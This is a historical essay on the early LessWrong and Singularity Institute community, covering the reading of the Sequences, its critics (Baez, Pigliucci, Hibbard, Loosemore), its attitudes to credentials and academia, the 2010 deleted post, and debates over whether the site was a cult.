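Telling a newcomer to read the Sequences could be reasonable, because where everyone had read them, people could discuss uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) without first arguing about whether consciousness is physical. They could also point out in a sentence that a dispute was only about the meaning of a word. Yudkowsky had been tired of repeating himself since 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI* he printed a fill-in-the-blank template for a conversation he kept having, in which somebody insists that an AI will develop some human desire, he explains why it needn't, and the argument starts over.

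Regulars who had answered the same objection many times had some excuse for sending the next critic to an essay. One that dealt with the objection took three or four minutes to read, and the critic could then say whether it had worked. But if regulars pointed to the whole collection, they were asking for ten weeks of evening reading without saying what the critic had got wrong. The critic couldn't answer without doing the reading, and might suspect that nobody had a better reply. Yudkowsky himself brought up doing the reading in a 2010 reply to Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who questioned the Institute's claims.

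The reply also made the essays look more convincing than they may have been. Unconvinced readers tended to stop reading before the end, so members could truthfully say that almost everyone who had read the Sequences accepted them. Members could also say that the few critics who finished and still disagreed had misunderstood.

Yudkowsky's essay warned explainers not to let an audience suspect that they thought they had special background knowledge or were a dozen steps ahead, because the audience would just find them condescending. Telling someone to go away and read 900,000 words clearly gives that impression.

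### The case of John Baez

If people disagreed because they hadn't read the texts, those who had read them should have agreed. In 2011 Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, asked Baez whether he would take the time to read the Sequences and the Institute's publications if Kruel told him that this was all he had to do to agree that AI mattered much more than climate change. Baez answered that he had already read most of them, and that he had interviewed Yudkowsky because he had been interested in AI and a possible singularity since about 1980.

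During the interview, Yudkowsky had tried to win Baez over. He argued that people who want to do good should compare how much is at stake and how much difference one more person would make. He said that millions already worked on the environment and hardly anyone on the danger from AI, which could destroy the whole future. He didn't know exactly what Baez should do with his life, he told him, but it was "not environmentalism".

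Baez kept working mainly on environmental problems. He told GiveWell (2012) that AI safety would be important one day, but that climate change and resource shortages were more pressing. He had seen no sign that powerful AI was close. He was not persuaded that AI risk deserved more money just because it had so little and the stakes were so high.

Baez also rejected the method behind that argument. To maximise expected utility, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the highest total. If every life counts equally, a one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth as much as saving 7,000 people for certain. Baez explained in *John Baez on Charity* that averages matter most when you make the same small bet many times, and that caution may be wise when you can bet only once. Asked where he would give $100,000,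 he chose Médecins Sans Frontières, because it was open about its finances and seemed to achieve its goals. He thought the Singularity Institute might conceivably do more good, but he would have needed time to find an organisation of that kind he trusted.

LessWrong members objected that Baez had misunderstood expected utility theory. A cautious person can give less weight to each additional life saved and still maximise expected utility, and a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways must be maximising expected utility of some kind. Baez replied that the theorem doesn't apply to choices like changing career, which people make once, from options that they can't fully list or rank. His critics were right that the calculation can allow for caution, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight to give a tiny chance of saving everyone,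 so Baez could accept it and still give his money to doctors.

Kruel was puzzled, and told Baez that either there was no strong case for AI risk or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it in thirty years. Someone answered that understanding of the singularity doesn't simply increase with intelligence. Neither considered that Baez might have understood the argument, given it some weight and ranked other problems higher. In *What To Do*, Kruel suggested that Baez and others who understood the arguments but did not act on them were "rationalizing". A commenter objected that Baez might just estimate the probabilities differently. Another suggested that the reason was social, because worrying about AI "makes one a weirdo" while working on the environment is normal.

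The length and vocabulary of the texts did not drive Baez away, and the argument influenced him. He said the interview had helped him decide not to do environmentalism "in the customary sense" and to look for something new that would use his mathematics. He started the Azimuth Project and worked on the mathematics of complex networks, among other things. He still disagreed about timing and about how to treat small probabilities, but he had considered both questions, and another hundred essays would probably not have settled them. He was only one reader, and he had read most of the material but not all of it.

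### Shorter versions

Members knew that the reading list was a problem. The member who had counted the words proposed a program that would show only the essays that depended on no others, then unlock more as the reader went along. He said this would not make the Sequences shorter. In 2011 volunteers began reposting the essays in their original order for discussion, each with a summary from the community's wiki. *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances* summarizes the original essay in three sentences. The reruns had reached that essay by October 2011, four years after Yudkowsky wrote it, so anyone who followed along was reading at about the same pace as the first readers.

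The summaries were useful to someone who wanted to know what Yudkowsky thought. They were less likely to persuade anyone, because people tend to explain only the last step of an argument, as one of the summaries points out. The Alignment Forum also has a summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, under the same title, which helps a reader decide whether to open the original.

The book edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, cut more. It has roughly 300 essays, fewer than half of the 702 in the member's count, and about 1,600 pages. In 2010 a commenter had hoped that a planned book by Yudkowsky would help, since people are more willing to read one book than hundreds of articles. The Institute, by then called MIRI, published this edition in 2015, too late for anyone who had given up before 2013. One reader finished it in about a month of bus rides and guessed that he had spent 22 hours reading.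 That is less than half of the 51 hours for the full set, though he read quickly, at more than 70 pages an hour.

People continued to select and explain the essays. In 2022 someone summarised every essay in "Highlights from the Sequences", an even shorter selection, and in February 2026 a reading group in Berkeley advertised its 71st meeting.

### Readers who liked the essays

Many people enjoyed the Sequences and didn't want them shorter. One reader said *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* had given him a clear concept for something he had only vaguely noticed, and that he now used it almost every time he talked to anyone. Another member became interested in the danger from AI only because Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning had impressed him. He thought few of the ideas were original and some were obvious, but that nobody could explain them so clearly and systematically without understanding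 them thoroughly. This made him ready to listen when Yudkowsky said something strange about AI.

The essays had the effect on this reader that Yudkowsky had hoped for. It may have helped that he found them for himself, on a blog, a few at a time. Another admirer had read them before he heard anyone say "you should read the Sequences", and was glad they hadn't felt like a school assignment. He suggested that members stop telling people to read them and just say they were "pretty damn awesome".

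## Attitudes to degrees, peer review and experts, 2007 to 2012

Academics who opened the Sequences were more likely than other readers to ask what qualified Yudkowsky to write them. He had never attended college, and he wrote very confidently about physics, philosophy and AI. In the spring of 2008 he told readers that they would sometimes have to overrule scientists who were following the rules of science correctly.

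### Science or Bayes

His test case was quantum mechanics. Physicists describe particles with a mathematical object called a wavefunction, which usually covers many possible outcomes, yet a measurement shows only one. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which has been standard for decades, the wavefunction "collapses" to that outcome. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, it never collapses. Every outcome happens in its own branch of the universe, and observers see only their own branch. In practice, the two interpretations appear to predict the same experimental results.

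In *The Dilemma*, an essay from May 2008, Yudkowsky argued that many-worlds is nevertheless clearly the better theory because it is simpler. He said that if you wrote both theories as computer programs, the collapse would take extra lines. He was relying on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that gives a hypothesis a higher starting probability the shorter its program is. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a theory that needs twenty more bits starts out about a million times less likely. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the starting odds by how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other. If both predicted it equally well, the odds don't change, so the shorter theory remains more likely.

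Yudkowsky thought the physicists who rejected many-worlds were obeying the rule that a new theory must make a new prediction and pass the test. He wanted a case in which that rule plainly gave the wrong answer, for when it "came time to break your allegiance to Science". He gave readers a choice of "rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity", and warned that he would rebut any clever way out in later essays.

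He also defended the rule well, arguing that scientists came to insist on experiments because people who try to be wise from an armchair drift into fantasy. If elegance were enough, someone would soon add angels to every theory. He doubted that teaching scientists about Solomonoff induction would remove the danger, and in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he conceded that the Bayesian way was "much harder to use than Science". He was therefore claiming that a careful reasoner can sometimes find the answer before anyone runs an experiment, though many who try will go wrong. The Institute needed something like this to be true, because nobody could run a safe experiment on an intelligence explosion.

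One reader wrote that many-worlds now seemed overwhelmingly likely, but it was "almost too good to be true" to understand something that brilliant physicists did not. The reader was suspicious of having believed the first explanation that made sense. Yudkowsky was delighted with the comment and opened his essay with it. But the reader's suspicion was reasonable, and an academic would have felt it more strongly.

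### A philosopher's hour on LessWrong

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (2010), Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, described spending about an hour on these essays. He had debated Yudkowsky on video and was already wary of anything to do with the Singularity, but he was sympathetic to Bayesian ideas and had used Bayesian statistics in his own research. He chose *The Dilemma* because its title suggested that Bayesian reasoning conflicts with science, while many philosophers think it describes science rather well.

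He found a passionate defence of many-worlds but no such argument. The essay continued two earlier ones, so he read those too and found fictional dialogues. They linked to still earlier essays, but "by then I had had enough". He then reconstructed the argument himself, much as Goertzel would do a month later with the case for AI risk, and rejected most of it. He argued that if two interpretations fit the data equally well, the evidence gives no one a reason to switch from one to the other, and that scientists who trusted simplicity or beauty had often picked the wrong theory.

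A commenter replied that theories can fit the data equally well without being equally probable, because some need longer programs to describe them. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky had caused some of the confusion by using "Bayes" as a slogan for his whole view of rationality. This seems right, because Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising odds, not for choosing the starting odds, and Yudkowsky's verdict came entirely from the starting odds. So a philosopher who knew the theorem well could truthfully say that the conclusion did not follow from it.

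Another commenter doubted that many-worlds was the shorter theory. Physicists need a rule that gives the probability of each outcome, and the standard theory includes that rule in its account of collapse. Many-worlds needs an extra assumption too unless someone can derive the rule from the remaining equations, and the commenter had never seen a derivation without "handwaving". He also thought Yudkowsky had described science wrongly, since scientists have always used simplicity to choose between theories. A journal's referees would probably have raised both objections before publication.

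Pigliucci was no expert on this subject either. He admitted that he did not understand quantum mechanics, and he had read three of the several hundred essays. But he read them as academics usually read unfamiliar work, by going to the boldest claim and looking for the argument behind it. He recommended a 475-page history of particle physics that he thought made one of Yudkowsky's points better, so length was not his only objection.

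### Yudkowsky's ranking of AI researchers

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that he was struck by how "ordinary" the people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were. He placed them above the average attendee at a mainstream AI conference, but well below John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and Peter Norvig, Google's research director. He attributed this to a selection effect, arguing that someone as able as Norvig knows what he can and can't do and succeeds at something else, so the field attracts people who don't see how difficult AGI is.

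Yudkowsky's main example was a man who ran a funded AGI project at a large corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and probably at least three times his salary. Over lunch, Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology and discovered that the man was a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that there was "no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project.

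The story is a fair argument against relying on credentials, though it concerns only one man. His degrees had not ensured that he knew how intelligence first arose, knowledge that seems relevant to building it. Yudkowsky had also helped to start an AGI project without passing a test, so an outsider could draw the same lesson about him.

He offered his own judgement in place of credentials. He wrote that anyone who had reached a sufficient level themselves would sense a "formidable mind" when they looked at Norvig's or McCarthy's website, but that people who thought every professor was bright would miss the difference. That made his ranking almost impossible to dispute, because anyone who disagreed might just be showing that they weren't good enough to judge. Peer reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but they normally have to give reasons that the author can answer. One reader asked whether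 "level" meant IQ, scientific achievement or agreement with Yudkowsky's beliefs. Vassar wrote in the same discussion that he would be astounded to find a creationist at his own level.

Yudkowsky also described a man with a master's degree in chemistry who was eager to work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had struggled to explain to him that he "didn't have a hope". The man replied that if someone with his degree wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anyone to help. One reader sided with the chemist, arguing that most progress comes from gradual improvement, so fifty people like him would be worth more than one person with Yudkowsky's IQ. Another answered that the best programmers may well be fifty times as productive as those who can barely attempt a task.

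Yudkowsky was less self-satisfied in the essay than these passages suggest. He admitted that comparing himself with other AGI researchers in his youth had left him "way too impressed with myself", when he should have compared himself with Norvig. He also said he did not mean to bash those researchers, though this may not have reassured the ones who had just read that they were ordinary.

### Recruiting without degrees

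An early recruiting page for the Institute, "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", made a worse impression. Jeff Kaufman, who talked to machine learning researchers about AI risk, reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that one of them had brought up the page and said it was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody of Yudkowsky. The page began by setting apart jobs that did not involve "deep AI issues" and that "any decent True Hacker" should be able to understand. Professors were more likely to be put off by the capital letters than programmers steeped in internet culture, who might have found them amusing.

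A more businesslike notice, *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote editors*, sought people to polish the Institute's articles from home. It said that "Age and credentials are irrelevant; only the product matters", and applicants edited an article as an unpaid trial. This is a sensible way to hire an editor, because anyone can see whether the draft has improved. It works less well for a theory about machines that don't exist yet. Outsiders look at degrees and publications partly because they can't judge such work themselves.

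The Institute had a stronger reason for discounting credentials: universities had barely studied its subject. A doctorate in AI showed that someone could do AI research, but not that they had thought about what goals a superhuman machine would have. In 2009, the Institute's project list in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* included conference and journal papers to "seed academic literatures" on questions such as how quickly AI might take off and which goals an AI could easily end up with. The Institute evidently saw some value in academic publishing, though critics later complained that it published too little.

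Hesitant applicants read in the same call that their timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". Yet the Institute set a very high standard for its researchers. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, it preferred young people partly because they were "not yet entrenched in careers and status games". An established mathematician would learn from this that his career counted against him. When a reader offered to help, Muehlhauser replied that the Institute also needed many people who weren't elite mathematicians. Another member took this as a brush-off and objected that professors don't tell students they are too stupid to contribute.

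*Building toward a Friendly AI team* went further, saying that the number of people on Earth who met all the requirements "may be very close to 0", so the Institute would have to create "superhero mathematicians". It would find people with enough mathematical ability, train them in AI risk and rationality, choose the most committed and trustworthy, and try them out for three months. None of these steps required a degree, but a qualified mathematician reading the plan would see that the Institute intended to judge him by its own standards, and that his achievements would get him only through the first step.

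### The autodidact

Horgan, the science journalist whose 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly, later wrote in Scientific American that Yudkowsky's writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact". He added that this was "part of his charm", and that Yudkowsky was funny, fresh and provocative even when he was annoying. One of Yudkowsky's essays had helped him understand Bayes' theorem, or at least given him the illusion that he did. Horgan was charmed enough to read on and ask more questions, but he still found Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines preposterous and compared them to the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

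Asked whether college was overrated, Yudkowsky said he saw no reason to disbelieve economists who thought it had mostly become a "positional good", something people want mainly because it puts them ahead of those who lack it. If they are right, employers learn more from a degree about who came out ahead than about what anyone learned. Many professors would agree with some of this, but they would also notice that the view suited Yudkowsky, who had no degree.

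Horgan risked little by being charmed, since he was writing a column, but a scientist deciding whether to spend a year on a problem had more at stake. Physicists and philosophers regularly hear from amateurs who claim to have settled a famous question that the experts are too closed-minded to understand, and from the outside Yudkowsky looked like one of these amateurs. He had few peer-reviewed papers, said physicists had got many-worlds wrong, and thought he had explained the dispute about free will by identifying the mental processes that produce it. Even years later, he referred Horgan to an old informal paper of his own for a detailed case for the intelligence explosion, saying it was "unfortunately" probably still the best source.

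Yudkowsky looked less like a crank on a closer reading. Cranks seldom admire the leaders of the field they are attacking, but Yudkowsky revered the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a champion of Bayesian probability, and credited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with changing how he thought. Many physicists also favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and one of them may have been telling Pigliucci so in the comments. Yudkowsky was unusual in how certain he was and how little patience he had with people who weren't.

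### The dispute over philosophy

Yudkowsky had even less patience with philosophers. In March 2011 Muehlhauser, who was running the Institute by the end of the year, argued on LessWrong that much of the Sequences belonged to an existing school of academic philosophy. Its members follow W. V. Quine, who held that philosophy is continuous with science and has no special access to truth. He wrote that they and LessWrong both believed that complex things are made of simpler ones, that there is no God, that nobody has free will that escapes cause and effect, and that a theory of knowledge should draw on the science of the mind. Muehlhauser concluded that LessWrong's readers could learn something from these philosophers.

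Yudkowsky thought the shared beliefs were unimportant. He thought LessWrong was different because it tried to "dissolve" philosophical questions by showing which processes in the brain make people ask them. He challenged Muehlhauser to name one question that Quine's followers had dissolved and to sketch the process, without sending him to a book. He expected the followers' work to teach "very bad habits of thought" that would leave people unable to do real work. His advice was "Assume naturalism! Move on! NEXT!", and he thought people could manage with whatever philosophy they picked up from books on AI.

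Muehlhauser mentioned the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's work on why looking into our own minds misleads us, and said he was already drafting a fuller answer. He also said philosophers could have clarified Yudkowsky's proposal for giving an AI humanity's "extrapolated" wishes, in which Yudkowsky had not distinguished between working out the best means to what people already want and working out what they would come to want after reflection. Yudkowsky answered that he had been writing about means and ends since 2001, though with "nonstandard terminology", and had left the distinction out on purpose because it confused people.

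Neither man convinced the other. Yudkowsky's challenge was reasonable, and Muehlhauser did not produce a complete example on the spot. But the test was narrow, because a philosopher can find a mistake in an argument without explaining which process in the brain caused it. Yudkowsky did admit that it had been an error to use nonstandard terms such as "supergoal", which could puzzle philosophers.

Muehlhauser had a personal reason to object, because reading philosophers of this kind had helped him leave fundamentalist Christianity and had led him to most of LessWrong's usual positions before he became a regular reader. He told Yudkowsky that advising people not to read such philosophy outside LessWrong felt "very paternalistic and cultish". He admired the Sequences and agreed with nearly all their conclusions, so his criticism is harder to attribute to hostility than an outsider's would be.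 The Institute soon put him in charge even though he had defended academics, which shows that contempt for them was not a condition of membership.

### Kruel's letters to researchers

Kruel, who had publicly questioned the Institute's claims in 2010, asked a range of AI researchers about the risk and published their answers on LessWrong as a series of interviews. He explained that he did this because he could not tell whether Yudkowsky knew what he was talking about, since Yudkowsky could have told him anything about AI. He saw no point in asking researchers to read the Sequences first, because they had no reason to suspect that Yudkowsky knew something they didn't.

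Members voted the interviews up, and Muehlhauser listed the project among useful things volunteers could do. But one member complained that Kruel did not understand the Institute's claims and wrote to researchers "in a style that looks crankish". This member thought a wacky letter full of absurd-sounding claims was an excellent way to prejudice researchers against the subject. Another found some of the questions "cringe-inducing" but valued the series because some of the answers were thoughtful and well argued. Kruel replied that he had asked for comments on his questions beforehand, had emailed the Institute several times for advice and had never claimed to represent it. He added that nobody could ask a lot of researchers about this topic without sounding a bit wacky.

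If he was right about that, an impeccable letter from a professor would have run into some of the same trouble. The interviews can't show how much, because a researcher who took Kruel for a crank could delete his email without replying. They do show that some working researchers were willing to discuss the danger with a stranger who had no academic standing.

### Would academics have listened anyway?

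Academics had neglected the subject long before anyone at the Institute could have offended them. The statistician I. J. Good, who had excellent credentials, described the intelligence explosion in 1965, fourteen years before Yudkowsky was born. Hardly anyone at a university took up the problem. A doctorate and a list of publications would probably not have won Pigliucci over to Yudkowsky's conclusions either. Pigliucci wrote in his essay that he had heard David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers, lecture on the Singularity and was "not too impressed".

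The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci spent an hour looking for an argument in essays where Yudkowsky told readers to abandon their allegiance to science, and came away with a lower opinion of LessWrong. The Singularity Institute could not expect many philosophers to spend that long. A short paper that stated its assumptions and answered the obvious objections might not have changed Pigliucci's mind about many-worlds, but it would have given him less reason to think Yudkowsky was confused.

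So the Institute's attitude can't be the main reason why universities ignored AI risk, though it probably put off some of the few academics who looked. Many of the machine learning researchers Kaufman spoke to in 2017 did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risks from superintelligence, so nothing Yudkowsky had written about experts could have put them off. But the researcher who remembered the recruiting page had come to dislike everything connected with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

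## Contrarian customs and public quarrels, 2003 to 2010

An academic who disliked the recruiting page could ignore it, but anyone who wanted to argue with the community had to get used to how its members argued. Members said bluntly when they thought someone was wrong, and they would not drop a conclusion just because it sounded absurd.

### Why members were blunt

The most explicit custom was Crocker's Rules, named after Lee Daniel Crocker, an early contributor to Wikipedia. Someone who declares these rules gives up the right to politeness so that other people can concentrate on conveying information. According to LessWrong's *Crocker's rules*, anyone who then takes offence has only himself to blame. Declaring the rules does not entitle a person to insult others, or require others to accept the same treatment.

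A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Crocker's Rules* defended the custom by imagining a writer called Alan, whose essays get no votes on social news sites. His friends can see that the structure is clumsy, but they know how hard he worked and don't want to hurt him, so he never finds out. Similarly, if all the members of a group keep their doubts to themselves out of politeness, each takes the others' silence for agreement, and the group may adopt a plan that few of them believe in. People who thought humanity would get only one chance with AI had good reason to fear this.

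Another member in the same discussion planned to stay polite no matter what anyone had declared. This member called the idea that the rules were a technique for becoming more rational "Vulcan rationality", after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. Rudeness can also lose information, because people who expect insults stop volunteering what they know.

Members tended to treat open disagreement as a sign of respect, since nobody bothers to correct a person they have dismissed. People who already had friends on the site found this easier to believe. A newcomer whose first comment drew several rebuttals could not know that the critics meant them respectfully.

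Public voting made approval and disapproval visible. In June 2000, on a transhumanist mailing list, Yudkowsky complained that email gave a group no way to show disapproval. People in a room can snort or walk away, he argued, but an argument on a list can go on forever because nobody knows who won. He then called another member "an insulting and condescending idiot" and offered this as his solution.

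LessWrong's karma votes solved the problem more gently, because readers could disapprove with a click. For most users, the software also hid any comment that scored below −3 until they clicked to open it. By 2012 a member could cast at most four downvotes for each point of karma, so members with the most karma had the most power to hide comments. One critic complained that he needed 413 more points before he could downvote anything, and a regular replied that the limit stopped trolls from distorting the scores. A newcomer with a score of −5 still could not tell whether readers had found a mistake, disliked the tone or held the opposite opinion.

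Members were also willing to defend odd conclusions, and their usual example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. In a discussion under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one member explained that the site existed partly to help people overcome the "absurdity heuristic", the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound silly. Another suggested practising on claims that sound absurd but are backed by plenty of data, instead of on predictions like the Singularity. This was good advice, because beginners could then have checked their reasoning.

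In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that parents who do not sign their children up for cryonics are "lousy" parents. If cryonics has a fair chance of saving a child's life and the family can afford it, the remark is harsh but follows naturally, as it would if parents refused their child an operation. Parents who doubted that cryonics worked would have noticed mainly the insult. Those who might have listened to the argument now had to admit that they had been failing their children if they accepted it. One LessWrong member believed that most contributors even to that site had not signed up.

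### Hibbard and the general public, 2003

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised the Institute's ideas about Friendly AI on SL4 in May 2003. The argument was partly about whether the public should have authority over such a powerful technology. A member who signed as Samantha thought it plainly foolish to trust the public with this. She wrote that the vast majority of Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, and added, "Your faith in them is touching."

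Her message is evidence of one member's opinion, not of the Institute's policy. Hibbard, who kept a copy on his website, was a critic and so had a reason to preserve it. But the message would have put off anyone who thought that a small group shouldn't decide everyone's future, and that people should have a say in decisions that might kill them whether or not they know algebra.

Hibbard was not driven away. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he responded to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more. He thought the new theory had improved in one way, by no longer relying on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but that it still ignored politics. He thought the Institute was unlikely to build a true AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and that the government would take over the project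 if it did. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. When Davida tried to patent an encryption device in 1977, the government would not let him publicise his work. Hibbard also doubted that voters would stop other groups from building AI, since the voters would want its benefits.

The two men also disagreed about how to give an AI its values. Hibbard wanted it to learn them from expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky had ridiculed proposals of this kind by describing a machine that covers the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would surely be at least as good as an ordinary person at telling a human being from a drawing. That misses part of the danger, because a machine could tell the two apart and still make smiley faces if its training had rewarded it for them. Hibbard made a stronger point when he noted that Yudkowsky expected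 his own system to recognise human screams but had not explained why it would succeed where others failed.

Yudkowsky's proposal did count everyone's wishes, but only after the AI had corrected them for ignorance. A reader who had seen Samantha's message might have suspected that the public would have no say until an AI had corrected people's opinions.

### Loosemore and the bank teller, 2006

In August 2006 Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, fell out with Yudkowsky on SL4 over a famous psychology experiment. Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter on errors of reasoning. In the experiment, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice at university, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. That answer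 must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that the students were answering a different and more sensible question. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "a bank teller" as the alternative to "a feminist bank teller" usually means one who is not a feminist. He gave a similar explanation for an experiment in which people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. He suggested that the people who judged only the flood had never thought of earthquakes, but admitted that he had not tested this. His larger worry was that researchers who saw human thinking as bad probability theory would overlook what it did well, and so design their AI badly.

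Yudkowsky replied that researchers had disproved this explanation of the Linda problem "a dozen ways from Tuesday". He told Loosemore to read the literature, and summed up his advice as "RTFM!", a rude programmers' abbreviation for "read the manual". Loosemore had named several psychologists who he said agreed with him. Yudkowsky looked up two of them, found no work by them in the relevant field, and described Loosemore as "rather ignorant and rather unaware of it".

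Psychologists had tested clearer wordings of the Linda question, which made the error less common but did not eliminate it. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the idea was old, but he overstated how completely the experiments had refuted it. Loosemore had also weakened his own case by making the usual mistake on a related puzzle about strings of red and green results, then insisting that this did not show he had been irrational.

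The dispute then moved away from Linda. By Loosemore's account, he offered to accept the verdict of any outside expert, and Yudkowsky responded by banning him from SL4 and forbidding further discussion of the affair. One person who later read the exchange wrote that Yudkowsky had accused Loosemore of incompetence and dishonesty. This reader found the call for an adjudicator obnoxious, but thought nobody should have the power to ban an opponent in the middle of their own argument. Others who had been on the list were divided. One thought Yudkowsky was basically correct and the ban "more than a little bit disproportionate". Another recalled that traffic on SL4 fell for months and that many people moved to a new list started by Goertzel, probably out of disgust, though some people leave a list after any quarrel.

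The quarrel was still causing trouble in 2012, when a LessWrong member wrote that Yudkowsky could have let Loosemore save face. By calling people stupid, the member wrote, Yudkowsky risked needlessly hurting the community's cause, especially when he was basically right. The Institute now had an enemy with plenty of time to criticise it online. Loosemore was calling the community "cult-like" and complaining that its supporters brought up his ban whenever he spoke. Muehlhauser had recently done so on Facebook, after Loosemore claimed that LessWrong had put his comments in the trash. Muehlhauser replied, correctly, that readers had voted the comments down and anyone could still open them. He then compared the claim to the dishonesty that, he said, had got Loosemore banned six years earlier.

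Loosemore exaggerated, so his account alone doesn't show that the community suppressed dissent. But he was certainly banned, and a researcher who watched it happen would have learned that a dispute about experimental psychology could end in public disgrace.

### The deleted post, July 2010

In July 2010 Roko, a LessWrong contributor, posted the idea that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky called him an idiot in a public reply, deleted the post and kept removing discussion of the idea. Roko left the site.

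Readers who had missed the post could judge only the reaction to it. A newcomer cited the affair as a red flag, and a long-time reader wrote that it had "forced me to seriously consider the hypothesis that Eliezer Yudkowsky went crazy". The long-time reader stayed, having learned over years on the site that most people there were sane, but someone who arrived that month had no such experience to weigh against the deletion. The site had also lost one of its few regulars who could write for outsiders.

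Members later debated how much the deletion should lower their trust in Yudkowsky. One argued that a good reasoner who trusted him should conclude that the idea was more dangerous than it looked. Another gave the example of a neighbour, Tim, who says aliens are out to get him. Suppose you give Tim's word a credibility of one half and the aliens one chance in ten billion. You will take the aliens far too seriously if you revise your opinion of them before your opinion of Tim. Once you have lowered your opinion of Tim, his story hardly changes what you think about aliens. An outsider with no reason to trust Yudkowsky could think less of him, rather than worry more about the idea, without doing any arithmetic.

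The argument for secrecy was respectable. One member compared the case to Dan Kaminsky's. Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a serious flaw in the internet's address system in 2008 and helped get it fixed before he published the details. But other engineers could confirm that flaw. The member conceded that secrecy about a threat most people considered absurd would not make anyone look less absurd. Another pointed out that outsiders had the money and attention the Institute wanted, and would need an explanation they could check step by step. It was hard to give them one without repeating the idea.

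Deleting the post made people curious and so failed even to keep it quiet. One critic said that nearly everyone he knew of who had read it, apart from AI researchers and LessWrong regulars, found it ridiculous and was more surprised that the Institute had bothered to suppress it.

Later that year, a protester reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that he had promised to raise existential risk by 0.0001% whenever someone censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had just deleted a post, and the protester claimed to have kept his promise twenty minutes later. If his claim was literally true, he had added one chance in a million of ruining humanity's future because of a blog post. He denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a law, which also changes what people stand to lose. The title suggests that other members voted him down heavily. A newcomer who found this page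 first might have been more alarmed by his protest than by the censorship.

### Scoring LessWrong as a cult

A few weeks after Roko left, members debated whether they belonged to a cult. One had compared Singularitarianism, transhumanism and cryonics with the seven cult checklists on a Wikipedia page and reported that they matched none, even though anti-cult activists had a strong incentive to make their lists broad.

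Another member applied two of the lists to LessWrong itself and got the opposite result, judging it "a likely cult" on both. Using the sociologist Eileen Barker's list, the member objected that many people accepted Yudkowsky's conclusions without being able to follow the mathematics, that some had chosen cryonics on his advice, and that religious believers were not welcome to argue their case. Using Shirley Harrison's list, the member objected that Yudkowsky believed he had a special mission and that critics were told to read the Sequences as if they were revealed truth.

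A third member went through the same two lists and concluded that LessWrong was probably not a cult. Two to four of Barker's six points applied, but only the leaders' focus on a single goal applied strongly. Plenty of people had argued against cryonics on the site and received good karma for it. The second member had also objected that volunteers' work helped to pay Yudkowsky's salary, but the third replied that by that standard anyone who promotes the charity they work for is running a cult. The third member offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky earned far more than researchers at similar non-profits. Someone found a tax form showing that he had received $88,610 in 2008, and also found that the median income in his city was about $69,000. This comparison did not settle the bet, because most people in the city were not researchers at non-profits.

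Members mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about which ones were signs of a cult. A long reading list could be seen as coursework or as scripture, and Olympic teams also focus intensely on a single goal. The checklists could not settle the question. The debate was mildly reassuring, since cults seldom let members rate them in public, but newcomers who found the page would still have learned that regulars felt the need to ask whether the group was a cult.

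### Friedman's complaint about distraction

Patri Friedman, founder of the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating cities, was more worried that LessWrong was a waste of time. The site promised to teach "instrumental rationality", the skill of achieving your goals. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), Friedman argued that the hard part for most people is making themselves do what they already know matters, instead of whatever is most fun. He thought LessWrong, a stream of short, entertaining posts for people who liked ideas, distracted its readers from their work. He considered it worse than ordinary entertainment because readers felt they were improving themselves and so had less reason to try anything harder.

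Friedman supported this with research showing that people become experts through deliberate practice, which takes effort, is aimed at a particular skill and is not much fun in itself. Reading a blog hardly counts as that kind of practice. He wanted groups that met in person to train under paid coaches, more like a gym than an evening in a bar. He also wanted members to review existing books on self-improvement before inventing their own methods. He did approve of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, because people who read it knew they were relaxing.

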